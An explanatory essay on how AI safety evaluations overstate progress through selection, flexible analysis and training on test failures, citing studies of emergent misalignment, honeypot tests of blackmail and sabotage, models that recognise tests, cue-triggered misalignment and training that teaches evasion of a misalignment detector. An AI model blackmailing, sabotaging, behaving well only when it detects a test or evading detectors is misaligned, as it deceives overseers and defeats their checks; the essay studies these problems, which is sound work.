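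Some of the evidence for early stopping is too strong to dismiss as luck. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply, and the search selected step 8 with both seeds. But for Qwen3-235B, it selected step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point found in one run may be too late for the next.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the early-stopped versions of these two models with system prompts (standing instructions to the model) written to bring out misbehaviour. When instructed to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Under three hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, almost as often as the fully trained version (52% to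 53%) and well above the version trained on secure code (21% to 27%). They concluded that early stopping had suppressed the Qwen model's misalignment rather than removed it.

A sounder rule would set a limit on acceptable deterioration and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. An imprecise test would then be harder to pass.

### Reporting a score after a search

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN for reporting results after a search among many candidates. They designed it for searches over prompts and similar settings of a fixed model, but it needs only a table of scores, so developers could apply it to fine-tuned versions too. It works as follows:

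1. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and tests all of them on items that the search did not use.
2. The developer splits these items at random into two halves. Scores on the first half determine a weight for each candidate, with better candidates getting more weight. The second half supplies the scores for the weighted average.
3. The developer repeats this with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
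4. To get a confidence interval, the developer randomly changes the importance of each test item many times and sees how much the result would move. This includes the effect of each item on the weights.

The method uses weights instead of choosing a single winner because, when two candidates are nearly tied, the winner changes from split to split, and the usual interval calculation doesn't account for that variation. In a simulation with two candidates, 95% intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted version.

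SIREN did well in simulations where the true value was known. When the candidates were equally good, its average error stayed within 0.4 points, regardless of how many there were. With fifty candidates, its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 49% for the ordinary interval around the best score.

The experiments with real models are harder to interpret. They covered 176 combinations of eleven models, two subjects, two search methods and four search budgets. On average, the best raw score was 1.85 points from the reference value, and SIREN's estimate was 0.24 points from it. But the reference was the performance of SIREN's own rule, which picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates weighted more heavily. In these experiments the weights were almost equal, so a candidate that scored ten percentage points higher than another was only about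 11% more likely to be picked. A developer who deploys the top candidate should usually expect better performance than this rule gives, so much of the 1.85-point gap reflects a different choice of candidate rather than an exaggerated score.

When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the gap disappeared. The best raw score was off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about whether the search had beaten the default settings in 165 of the 176 cases. This comparison probably makes the best raw score look more accurate than it is, because it took each candidate's score on the full set of test items as its true value, ignoring any luck in that set. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the winner's curse than either comparison.

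A developer who intends to release one version can measure that version on fresh prompts. SIREN is more useful for comparing two training methods when one team has tried many more versions than the other. In the simulation where two equal systems had fifty and three candidates, SIREN's intervals overlapped in every trial, so a developer who required separate intervals before declaring a winner would never have declared a false one. But overlapping intervals do not show that two methods are equally good. SIREN's results also apply only to the shortlist from one completed search, and a new search could produce better or worse candidates.

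## Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Deciding what to count after seeing the outputs gives a developer several chances to pass by luck, even if they train only one version and test it once.

In the running example, suppose the 200 prompts consist of 100 single requests and 100 long conversations, and the version's true failure rate is 8% on each kind. The spot check finds 15 failures, too many to pass. Reading the outputs, the developer notices that only four failures came from single requests, and reports that the training worked on single requests. If the conversations had looked better, the developer would have reported those instead. The chance that at least one of the two groups meets the 5% pass mark is 33%, compared with 6.9% for the full set.

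### One analysis among many possible ones

Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. In their notation, y is the data, T is the test, and φ stands for choices such as which cases to exclude and which comparison to make.

- T(y): the researcher runs the only possible test.
- T(y; φ): the researcher runs one of many possible tests, having fixed φ in advance.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but other data would have led to another φ.
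- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers run only one test but let the data determine φ without noticing. This makes the p-values misleading, because a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. A developer who can tell at a glance which half looks better, and then calculates only that rate, has the same 33% false positive rate as one who calculates both.

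Their examples include two psychology studies, published in the same journal in 2013, that compared women at different points in the menstrual cycle. The first defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 and compared it with all other days, while the second compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. The first reported an effect on clothing across all women, and the second reported opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. Each choice was defensible, but so were the alternatives, and neither team had registered its choices in advance.

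Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to the view that a paper should report what the data showed, even if nobody expected it, but they point out that the p-value then loses its usual meaning and the result is exploratory. They add that the problem is minor when real differences are large and measurements are precise. The largest improvements in the ReSI experiments would survive most changes of measure, but a fall from 8% to 5% might not.

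### How quickly small choices add up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each began with 20 observations per group, and the simulated researcher could make up to four common choices after seeing the data. The table shows how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level in 15,000 simulated samples.

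| Choices left open | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender or look for a different effect by gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| Measure and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Measure, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

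Developers face similar choices when they have two judges or can add prompts, break results down by topic, or compare a version with several earlier ones. The simulated researcher tried every option, so the figures are upper limits for someone who makes a single choice by eye.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that researchers had regarded such flexibility as a minor offence until the simulations showed it was a serious one.

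### The choices in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation offers more choices than most psychology experiments, and changing one often takes only a line of code. The table lists a modest set of options for one test.

| Choice | Reasonable options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A general-purpose model with instructions, or a specialised safety classifier | 2 |
| Rubric threshold | Count partial compliance as a failure, or only full compliance | 2 |
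| System prompt | None, or the product's own | 2 |
| Temperature (how random the word choice is) | Zero, or the product's setting | 2 |
| Samples per prompt | One answer, or the majority verdict on five | 2 |
| Invalid outputs | Count as failures, count as passes, or exclude | 3 |
| Prompt subset | All prompts, or only the unambiguous ones | 2 |
| Baseline | The previous version, or the model before the campaign | 2 |
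| Headline benchmark | Any one of three | 3 |

These options allow 2⁷ × 3² = 1,152 different analyses. Most would give similar results, so they offer far fewer than 1,152 independent chances to pass, but a developer who can choose among them benefits from even small differences. Suppose every analysis had a true failure rate of 8% and a standard error of 1.9 points, and the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.9. The most favourable analysis would then show a failure rate of about 6% on average, by the formula for the best of several versions.

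In practice, the true failure rates also differ between measures. A rubric that ignores partial compliance gives a lower failure rate than one that counts it, however many prompts the developer uses. Comparing two versions under the same rubric removes much of this difference, unless training has changed the outputs in a way that affects one rubric more than the other. For example, if the new version partly complies with requests that the old version fully complied with, its failure rate would fall under the rubric that ignores partial compliance but not under the one that counts it.

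### Test format, scoring and invalid outputs

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much such choices matter for six leading models as of February 2026. Gringras collected 62,808 responses to four safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong Gemini model. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps.

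In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On questions from a bias benchmark, 94% of their multiple-choice answers and 99% of their open-ended answers were unbiased. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the share of independent answers was 34% in multiple-choice form and 53% in open-ended form. On a general knowledge test, the open-ended scores were nine points lower. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect differences in both format and scoring.

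Changing the format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57% against 42%) but less often in open-ended form (60% against 75%), so a developer could truthfully report either ranking.

The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. But splitting the questions removed the multiple-choice options from almost all of the parts, so the model was often answering a different kind of question. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The test format therefore probably caused much of the apparent loss of safety in those four models. The exact share is uncertain because the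 new prompts also told the model to consider the options.

The scoring method also affected the results. An earlier version of the study detected refusals with a keyword rule instead of the planned judge model. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The measured rate at which intermediate steps leaked information was 39% under the keyword rule and 4% under the judge. For DeepSeek's answers to borderline requests, the measured change was −14.2 points under the keyword rule and +3.6 points under the judge.

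Even the way unreadable answers are scored could change the direction of a result. Under ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool use, Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice safety score fell by 1.6 points if Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points if they were left out.

The study's conclusions changed with its data. Gringras stated in an earlier project summary that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks", citing a reliability coefficient of zero. The coefficient ranges from zero, where a model's average score gives no indication of how it would rank on other benchmarks and scaffolds, to one, where the ranking would stay the same. After the exclusions, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation included only five models, too few to tell whether an overall safety ranking is worthless or very reliable.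 The evidence that particular rankings depend on the test is much stronger than the evidence for a complete reversal.

### Temperature and the number of answers

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

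For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer differed from the verdict based on repeated samples 7.5% of the time, pooled across all four temperatures. The disagreement was 1.3% at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, and 9.7% at temperature 1. The results also varied with the judge. One judge gave more than one label across the 20 answers for 32% of the requests, and another did so for 27.3%.

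A single answer per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate at a given temperature, because luck on individual prompts averages out. It is less useful for deciding which prompts the training has fixed, because a prompt that fails 30% of the time will usually pass when the developer next tries it, even if the model has not changed.

With several answers per prompt, the developer must also decide how to combine them. Suppose a version fails 10% of the time on every prompt and gives five independent answers to each. The failure rate is 10% if the developer averages all the answers, 0.9% if a prompt fails only when most of its answers do, and 41% if one bad answer is enough. Each could be the right measure for some purpose. The 41% matters when someone can keep asking until the model complies, while the average better describes ordinary use. A developer who chooses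 among them after seeing the results can make the same version look much safer or much less safe.

### Fine-tuned models that lose other abilities

Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3%, at the highest temperature, and suggested that the models might simply have been less coherent at that setting. Fine-tuning can also make a model look safer when it has only stopped answering properly.

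In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, with four combinations of training settings for each. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. Some of the models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions replied with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A judge that checks only for compliance could easily make the opposite mistake and count them as refusals.

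The conclusion also depended on when training stopped. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, the two largest models were about as harmful as before fine-tuning, while one of the two smaller models was more harmful and the other was less harmful. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have reported a clearer loss of safety than one who stopped after five.

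Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by the model's performance on the task it is learning, and report that performance alongside safety. The final checkpoints usually did best on the task, so a developer would probably use those. Researchers following this rule still have to decide which task to use and how to measure performance on it, but they choose the training settings without using the safety scores. In a safety campaign, they would also check that a version with few failures can still answer harmless requests.

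### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Researchers sometimes learn from a model's outputs that their measure is wrong, and fixing it means changing the rules after seeing the data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes how a student team at Georgia Tech looked for emergent misalignment in a small Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary datasets, including medical questions, customer support and fiction. The team asked each version 48 questions, 15 times each, and began with the judge instructions from the original emergent misalignment research.

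Many of the answers the judge marked as misaligned looked like habits picked up in training rather than a general change of character. The model trained on fiction answered serious questions with stories, and models trained to produce database queries replied with code. The team argued that such habits are a form of overfitting, in which a model applies its training too widely, and that only a generally harmful persona should count as emergent misalignment. They gave the judge a description of each training dataset and told it to ignore these habits. The measured rates fell, leaving only traces of emergent misalignment in the finance and fiction models.

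One of the original study's authors replied that he had also revised his judge instructions many times and checked the results by hand. His instructions already had a separate label for irrelevant code, because models trained on code sometimes produced it for no reason. He thought the exact rules mattered less for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for comparing its strength between models, since one model might score worse only because it had picked up more habits from its training data.

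Both sides had good reasons to revise the instructions, and keeping a judge that misclassifies fiction as malice would not have made the results more accurate. But the new instructions include what each model was trained on, which could influence the judge's verdicts. The categories also overlap. For example, one model trained to write in capitals told a user, in capitals, to take far more of a sedative, which is both a trained habit and dangerous advice. A developer who revises a rubric after seeing results can limit the problem by freezing the new rubric and applying it to new outputs from every version of the model, including the baseline.

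### Reporting every reasonable analysis

The strongest protection against forking paths is to commit to an analysis before collecting the data. For existing data, Simmons and colleagues recommend disclosing all measures and exclusions, and showing that the result holds under many equally valid analyses. They call their method for showing this a specification curve, where a specification is one complete set of analysis choices.

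The developer lists the reasonable options for each choice, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs all the rest. A chart then shows the estimates in order of size, with the choices that produced each one listed below it. Readers can see how much the result varies and which choices cause the variation. In the example with 1,152 analyses, they might learn that the failure rate fell with every judge, but only if partial compliance did not count as a failure.

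The analyses share the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. To test the curve as a whole, a developer can randomly choose, for each prompt, whether to swap the old and new versions' outputs, then rerun every analysis. Repeating this many times shows how often a curve as favourable as the real one would arise if the two versions behaved alike.

Gringras ran 18 specifications, combining three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by between 27% and 49%. In a broader set that varied nine choices, it lowered the odds in 249 of the 256 specifications that included it. The result for a scaffold in which a second model call criticises the first answer depended far more on the specification. This scaffold slightly reduced safety in the main analysis, but 74% of the specifications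 in the broader set showed a significant improvement. A developer who reported only one analysis could have claimed that the scaffold reduced safety or that it improved safety.

A specification curve still depends on someone's list of reasonable choices. Gringras identified 29 kinds of choice in advance, but the main curve varied only three. The proportion of favourable analyses is also easy to change, since adding ten slightly different lenient rubrics and one strict one would make a result look robust without any new evidence. If one measure is clearly better than the others, its result should count for more than the average of the whole set.

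A specification curve also cannot correct a mistake that all its analyses share. While testing commercial scaffolds, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on a factual test. The scoring program had been reading the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw outputs, after the specification curve had not revealed it.

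Every specification also uses the same version and prompts. If the developer chose that version because it scored best on those prompts, chance has probably inflated all the estimates somewhat. If the developer trained it on those prompts, all 1,152 analyses could show an improvement that does not extend to other prompts.

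## Training on the failures the test found

Training on the failures found in a spot check can lower the failure rate on similar prompts much more than the overall rate. In the running example, the developer could take the 16 or so failing prompts, generate thousands more like them, pair each with a good answer and retrain. Suppose this lowers the failure rate on prompts of that kind from 8% to 1%, but the new version still fails on 8% of all other prompts. If prompts of that kind make up a tenth of what users send, the overall rate falls only to 7.3%. Testing 20,000 more of them would measure the 1% very precisely but wouldn't measure the failure rate on the other nine-tenths.

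### How a test gets into the training data

The simplest way for test items to enter training data is by being copied into it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had tried to filter out test items, and they have since fixed the error.

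Lookalikes, which pose the same problem in different words, are harder to filter out because most filters work by matching text. No single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the lookalikes they had found.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or lookalikes of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for MuSR (reasoning) and MBPP (programming).

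| Training data | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR copies | +22 | +21 | −1 |
| MuSR lookalikes | +20 to +22 | +20 to +22 | 0 to +2 |
| MBPP copies | +17 | +2 | −6 |
| MBPP lookalikes | +9 | +7 | +12 |

The model trained on MBPP copies had mostly memorised particular items, so testing it on the untouched half of the benchmark would have revealed the problem. Training on half of MuSR improved scores on the untouched half just as much, so testing on fresh items from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

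The flat score on the related benchmark suggests that the model had learned MuSR rather than reasoning in general. This is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored 28% on that benchmark, where random guessing scores about 24%. Training on the MBPP lookalikes did improve the score on the benchmark related to MBPP, so this kind of training sometimes teaches a broader skill. These benchmarks also test ability, and results on safety tests may differ. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the main benchmark, a related one on which the model scores well above chance.

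Information from the test can also reach the training data through the developer's ideas. A developer may read the failures, form a theory about them and write new training data without copying or imitating any test item. No filter can detect this, but it can also be how a developer finds a real fix.

### *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic trained against blackmail and sabotage using both examples that resembled the test and material that taught ideas. Kutasov and colleagues first considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations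 without tools, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with access to email.

The team first tried to fix the failures by training on scenarios like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of honeypots, which are situations that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Training on transcripts in which the assistant simply declined helped little. Responses with more open reasoning worked much better. To get these, the team gave Claude instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning as it wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training.

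The table compares these datasets with the much smaller set of conversations in which the model only gives advice. Sizes are in tokens (words or pieces of words). The last column comes from an older version of Anthropic's behavioural audit, an open-ended test in which another model invents scenarios and scores the tested model's behaviour.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Failure rate on the honeypot test | Misaligned behaviour in the audit |
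|---|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% | Baseline |
| Honeypots, smaller set | About 30 million | 15%, or 3% with better responses | No reduction |
| Honeypots, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% | No reduction |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% | Best result |

Kutasov and colleagues say that training directly on the test distribution is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic trained only two of its released models on honeypots. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

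They do consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of the problem and fixing the tested behaviour fixes nearly all of it. But they saw the blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure.

*When can we trust model evaluations?* makes a related distinction between testing what a model can do and testing what it tends to do. Training on the exact task is a good way to test ability, since a model that still fails probably lacks it. But the training also changes the model's tendencies on that task, so it is a poor way to test them.

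The advice data was not entirely independent of the test either. To generate it, the team first gave Claude a summary of the worrying behaviour, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. What the team had learned from the failures therefore shaped the training data in a general way, and the improvement carried over to the audit.

Training data that looks unlike the test does not always produce such broad gains. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. The models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests that involved carrying out tasks with tools. These results do not contradict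 Anthropic's, because OpenAI left out safety training and used different documents. Still, a developer cannot assume that one team's success will transfer.

### Selecting with a detector and training against it

A developer can use a test to reject bad versions without training on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is a good idea and training against the detector is "doomed". In its example, 90% of versions are misaligned, and the detector passes 90% of aligned versions and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer keeps retraining until a version passes, that version has a 50% chance of being aligned, much as in the earlier calculation.

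Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails the detector. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to evade detection, training will probably make that change. Every version then passes, but still only 10% are aligned.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, points out that this leaves out a possible benefit. The odds that a passing version is aligned are

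(odds before the test) × (pass rate of aligned versions / pass rate of misaligned versions).

With selection, the odds that a version is aligned are 1/9 before the test. Aligned versions pass 9 times as often as misaligned ones, so a version that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training against the detector might make both kinds pass equally often, so that passing is no evidence of alignment. But if the same training makes more than half of all versions aligned, the developer is still better off than with selection. Such training can also do harm. A penalty for admitting mistakes, for example, would favour models that hide them over honest models with small faults.

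Neither essay can establish how often such training improves a model and how often it teaches evasion. The Anthropic campaign offers some evidence, because the team trained on data resembling the honeypot test and also used that test to judge a dataset unlike it. The second approach did better in the audit, which supports the case for selection, but the datasets differed in other ways. Claude rewrote the responses in the advice dataset to fit Anthropic's principles, which mattered a great deal in the controls, but Kutasov and colleagues describe no such step for the honeypot-like data.

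### How much information reaches the model

The argument for selection depends on how little the detector's results can influence the model. The table gives rough upper limits on this influence, in bits, for twenty rounds of the 200-prompt spot check with a failure rate of 8%. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| What the developer or the training process receives | Information in 20 rounds |
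|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 4 bits |
| The number of failures | 80 bits |
| Which prompts failed | 1,600 bits |
| The text of 16 failing answers per round, 1,000 characters each | 320,000 bits |
| A reward from the detector for each of 10,000 training attempts per round | 200,000 bits |

The first row is small because the developer learns only which round produced the first pass, if any did. The second-to-last row assumes one bit per character of English, the rate Arora and Zhang (2021) used in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* to measure how much test information researchers' ideas can carry. The last row is for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It uses a figure of about one bit per attempt, from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

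Arora and Zhang imagined an expert who knew everything in the field up to the day the test set was created and nothing since. The information that matters is the length of the shortest description from which this expert could reproduce the model. A description of k bits can pick out at most 2ᵏ different models, so the earlier limit for the best of K versions applies with K = 2ᵏ. The expected overstatement is at most about

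σ√(2k ln 2),

where σ is the standard error of one score. In the running example, 4 bits allow an error of up to about 4.5 points. With 80 bits the limit is about 20 points, more than the failure rate itself, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

These limits describe the worst case. Arora and Zhang's description of ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, was between 426 and 1,032 bits long, depending on how they measured it. The classifier's error on 50,000 images was 4.5%, and the formula's guaranteed upper limit on its true error was between 7.4% and 9.5%. Arora and Zhang also cite a study of about a hundred machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle, which found little sign of overfitting to the test sets.

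Selection is also limited in how often it can find versions that evade the detector. If one version in 10,000 evades it, choosing among twenty independent versions will yield one that does at most 0.2% of the time. Training against the detector has no comparable limit, because each step builds on the last and can move the model towards evasion even if no early version evaded the detector.

But the limit on selection holds only if the developer does not use earlier results to design later versions. Most developers do use them, and the amount of information then depends on what they carry over. A one-sentence theory about the cause might contain a hundred bits, while thousands of similar examples generated from the failing prompts can carry over almost everything about the test. Training on those examples is training against the detector, even if the detector never supplies a reward.

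Counting bits has two further limitations. A few bits can make a large difference, since one bit is enough to choose between two completely different models. Reinforcement learning works well on language models despite supplying so little information, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out to explain why. The formula also covers only new prompts from the same population, so Anthropic could not have used it to anticipate the gap between the honeypot test and the audit.

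### Telling a repaired cause from a hidden symptom

A model whose failures were fixed at the cause can get the same score on the original test as one whose symptoms were only hidden. To tell them apart, a developer has to find conditions under which they would behave differently.

One option is to test with prompts that resemble the data that caused the fault. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions for emergent misalignment less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure code, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. These models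 could also pass the usual test but misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

The remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cue to try because they had planted the fault themselves, but a developer who doesn't know where a fault came from may never find the right cue.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with that model, describes 100 honeypots very similar to ones used in training. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Researchers then suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed related to recognising tests or fiction. The failure rate ranged from zero to 8% or 9%, depending on the pattern suppressed. Suppressing ten random patterns caused no misbehaviour.

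Anthropic notes that even the worst result, 8% to 9%, was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%, and concludes that test recognition explains only part of the improvement. With 100 prompts, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, although the worst of 14 results is also probably exaggerated. A research sabotage test gives clearer evidence of a real repair, because suppression raised the rate of misbehavior from zero to only a few percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time. However, suppressing a pattern might directly damage the model's reasoning or ethics, which is a weakness of the method.

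A developer can also test a theory about the cause by checking its predictions. If Claude misbehaved because its safety training had lacked tools, adding tools to that training should help, even in conversations that had nothing to do with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues took existing training conversations about harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, without changing the requests. The model never needed the tools, yet its score on the honeypot test improved faster than with the original conversations. The effect was small but significant, and it is hard to explain as practice on the test because none of the added material resembled the honeypots.

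## What happens when AI agents run the campaign

ReSI, the automated system described earlier, repeats a fixed procedure that people wrote. Developers have since begun to let AI agents, language models that can run programs and act on the results, decide what to try next. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that lowers failure rates on problems such as sycophancy with little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that worked on the open research problem of how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

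Agents can train far more versions of a model than a human team can, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance, but they also leave a record of every attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published such a record in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), from their work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues ran ten campaigns, each aimed at one alignment failure, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks. The agents trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a survey of known methods. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. In each round, an agent does the following:

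1. It reads the survey, its notes on its own earlier attempts and a leaderboard of all the methods so far.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method it wants to try.
3. It submits its code to a monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, for approval.
4. It trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. It sends the trained model to a separate evaluator and posts the scores for the other agents to see.

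A campaign ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, or about 160 per failure.

Each campaign had three to five scored benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. So a method that closes half the gap on three benchmarks and leaves a fourth unchanged scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 37.5%.

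### The safeguards

Using several benchmarks made it harder to succeed with a narrow trick. The jailbreak campaign, for example, combined three styles of attack. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw a test item, and the monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model. The system froze each short paper before training began, so an agent could not invent a new rationale once it knew the result.

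Scores can still guide the agents when the test items are hidden. By the count used earlier, a score on 200 items carries four or five bits of information. A campaign that tested 150 methods, with three to five scores each, would return roughly 2,000 to 4,000 bits, far too many for the worst-case formula to guarantee anything. The best evidence therefore comes from tests whose results the agents never received.

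There were two such tests for each failure. The first was a held-out benchmark, which Chen and colleagues used to choose among the top three methods on the leaderboard. The second was a behavioural audit with Petri, an open-source tool, in which a judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation. Nobody used the audit to choose a method.

Some held-out benchmarks were closer to the scored ones than others. The held-out test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, used a new setting where the model had tools. The held-out test for power seeking used different games from the same collection as the scored ones, so its results are weaker evidence that an improvement extends to new situations.

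The check for lost abilities allowed sizeable drops. It rejected a version only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following was entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a version usually failed only if a score dropped by more than 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores dropped in all ten campaigns, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every reported method passed. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but drops in all ten probably reflect a real loss.

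### What the agents achieved

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not use the held-out scores to pick these methods, so the winner's curse does not affect this result. In the audits, the reported methods also did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Luck in one set of test items is unlikely to explain all of these results.

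The scores the agents were trying to raise are less reliable. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

As a rough estimate, if a campaign has four benchmarks with 200 items each and a baseline of 50%, the standard error of the overall score is about 3.5 points. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck would then make the best one score about nine points too high. That cannot explain the 65-point lead on deception, but it is larger than some other differences in the study. For example, the best sycophancy score was six points lower in a campaign where the agents could not read one another's results. Chen and colleagues ran that campaign only once and call the result suggestive.

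The comparison with people also favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each.

### Agents scored on a single benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran four campaigns in which the agents saw scores from only one benchmark. The table shows how much of the gap the agents closed on that benchmark and what happened on the others. The prompt-injection figure is for the winning method, and the jailbreak figures are for the median agent's best method.

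| Benchmark the agents optimised | Gap closed on it | Winner's results on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 70.9% | −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap closed on two other benchmarks |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 69.3% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 24.2% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) | 79.2% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |

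The jailbreak campaigns used eight agents each and together trained and scored 453 methods. The winning methods' scores on other tests (from 0 to 1) hardly changed on average, because one rose and two fell. A developer who saw only the benchmark in the first column would have reported a large improvement that was probably real but did not extend to other tests of the same failure.

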